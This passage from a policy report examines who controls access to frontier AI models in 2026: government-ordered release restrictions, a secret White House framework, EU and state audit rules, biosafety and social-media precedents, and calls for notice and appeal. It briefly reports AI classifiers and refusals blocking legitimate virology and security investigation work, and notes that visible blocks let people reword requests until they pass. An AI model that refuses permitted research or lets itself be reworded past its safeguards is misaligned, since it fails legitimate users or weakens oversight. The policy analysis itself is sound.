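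The episode is evidence that a government can make a company change a safeguard within days. The government could also draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge, which Anthropic and Moussouris lacked, so its private reasons may have been better than its public ones. But outsiders had no way to check them, and the remedy was out of proportion to the flaw that Anthropic and Moussouris described. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is that the United States has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. Foreign scientists also lost access to Fable, and they can't vote out the officials responsible. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

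### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said the government had requested this and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted it as the quickest way to a general release. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

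Accounts of the government's role differ. The Next Web (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing who got the newest models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves companies' releases. Either way, a researcher outside the chosen group had nobody to apply to, because neither OpenAI nor the government had published criteria.

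The framework that Trump ordered in June could have supplied some criteria. The White House finalized it in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still secret in mid-October when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may review powerful models before release. But she points out that under older export rules, the government published the encryption key length or processor speed that required a license and kept only its methods of assessment classified. It could do the same with AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review.

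### What the law gives outside researchers

As of December 2026, the laws that involve outsiders mostly concern people who evaluate or audit the companies. The European Union goes furthest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models under its AI Act, and Meta has refused. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test the models that could cause the most serious harm, unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree to give some evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow the code's conditions.

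This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the provider chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The code is also voluntary, though signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

Audit laws in Illinois and California are about whether the largest developers keep their safety promises. California also requires these developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Great American AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require independent audits.

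These rules don't entitle ordinary researchers to anything. Auditors get access because they are appointed, and only for the audit. If an auditor found that Fable's biology classifier stopped most vaccine research, the auditor could report this, but a vaccine researcher still couldn't demand an answer from Mythos. Someone whose account Anthropic had closed for testing a jailbreak couldn't demand it back either. Audits could still help such people indirectly if auditors had to publish how many legitimate requests the filters stop in each field. Computer crime and copyright laws affect whether a company can sue a tester, but they don't oblige it to provide the model.

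### Review boards for dangerous biology

Biology has the longest experience of institutions judging research that could be misused. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the methods. It reversed itself a few months later after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. The experiments were already finished when the board reviewed them, so it could advise only on what to publish.

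The United States then moved the review earlier. From 2015, institutions with federal funding for biology needed a committee to check whether work on any of 15 agents and toxins involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If it did, the institution and its funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risks. Such a committee is a better judge of a virologist than a classifier that processes one question, because the committee knows the purpose of the work and the laboratory's record.

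Review worked less well when reviewers disagreed about which projects required it. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an earlier strain of the coronavirus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, but officials at the National Institutes of Health complained that nobody had told them. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them. A broader federal policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, Trump signed an order to replace it. Nobody knows how many accidents or attacks these reviews have prevented, because there is no comparable country without them.

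A provider could borrow this system by accepting a committee's approval of a whole project, so the committee wouldn't have to rule on every prompt. The provider would still need its own limits for requests outside the approved plan. The Boston dispute suggests that the provider, the university and the state would also have to agree beforehand on which studies need a second opinion. Otherwise a researcher could get a committee's approval and still find the model blocked.

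### Social media companies and their data

Social media is the better precedent for a company controlling research about itself. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement did not require this. The same year, Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and researchers reported canceling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms.

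Some of the companies' worries about privacy were reasonable, particularly after a researcher passed Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But they didn't have to prove that any of this research was dangerous, and they could end a study at any time for any reason. The academics who received the faulty data couldn't easily have detected the error.

The EU's Digital Services Act moves part of this decision from companies to regulators. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if the platform doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger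 security or trade secrets, and it must then suggest an alternative. A separate rule covers data that are already public, and nonprofit groups can use it too.

The law has begun to have some effect. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came more than two years after X's duties began, which is too slow to save a doctoral student's project. The route to internal data is still new, so its effect on research is harder to judge.

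A similar law for AI models could let a regulator overrule a provider that turned down a qualified scientist. It would have to cover more than the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers study the risks that platforms create but gives nobody a right to use a product as a laboratory tool. Security objections would also matter much more, because unblocking virology for the wrong person might help with a weapon, while sharing platform data with the wrong person may violate users' privacy. The regulator would need experts who could tell a genuine objection from an excuse.

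### Demands that several camps share

People who disagree about how much to block often agree that users should be told when they are blocked, get a reason and be able to appeal. Lambert and Mowshowitz disagreed about Fable's limits on AI development, but both objected to hiding them. Longpre and colleagues asked companies that suspend testers to give reasons and allow appeals.

In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On August 3, five senators asked the administration to explain whether affected companies would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal, and whether independent experts could take part (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also mentioned a company that OpenAI's models had broken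 into that summer. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models' refusals hindered its investigation.

Signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Public Citizen, a consumer organization that usually favors regulation, to the R Street Institute, which usually favors free markets. The senators and these groups were mainly concerned with how the government treats companies. But a virologist could ask Anthropic for what it asked of the Commerce Department. She gets a notice when Fable blocks her, but Anthropic doesn't promise her a ruling.

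The administration is the clearest opponent, since it has kept its framework secret. Kessler expects more rules on releasing frontier models, but he told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know that his office has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary path. Anthropic accepts visible limits but keeps the right to withdraw trusted access to its cybersecurity tools at its sole discretion.

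Providers have a security reason to say little about why they blocked a request, since a visible block helps people reword the request until it gets through. Even Moussouris, who wants far fewer blocks, suspects that the presence or absence of a refusal gives information away. A provider could address this by naming the rule a request triggered but not the exact words, and by having a person review appeals from researchers whose identity it has checked. That would take staff time and do little for anonymous users.

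Moussouris and the anonymous biologist on Cremieux's blog object mainly to what the filters stop, so explanations and appeals would not be enough for them. Anthropic could explain every virology block, hear every appeal and still reject most of them, because it intends to keep that work away from Fable.
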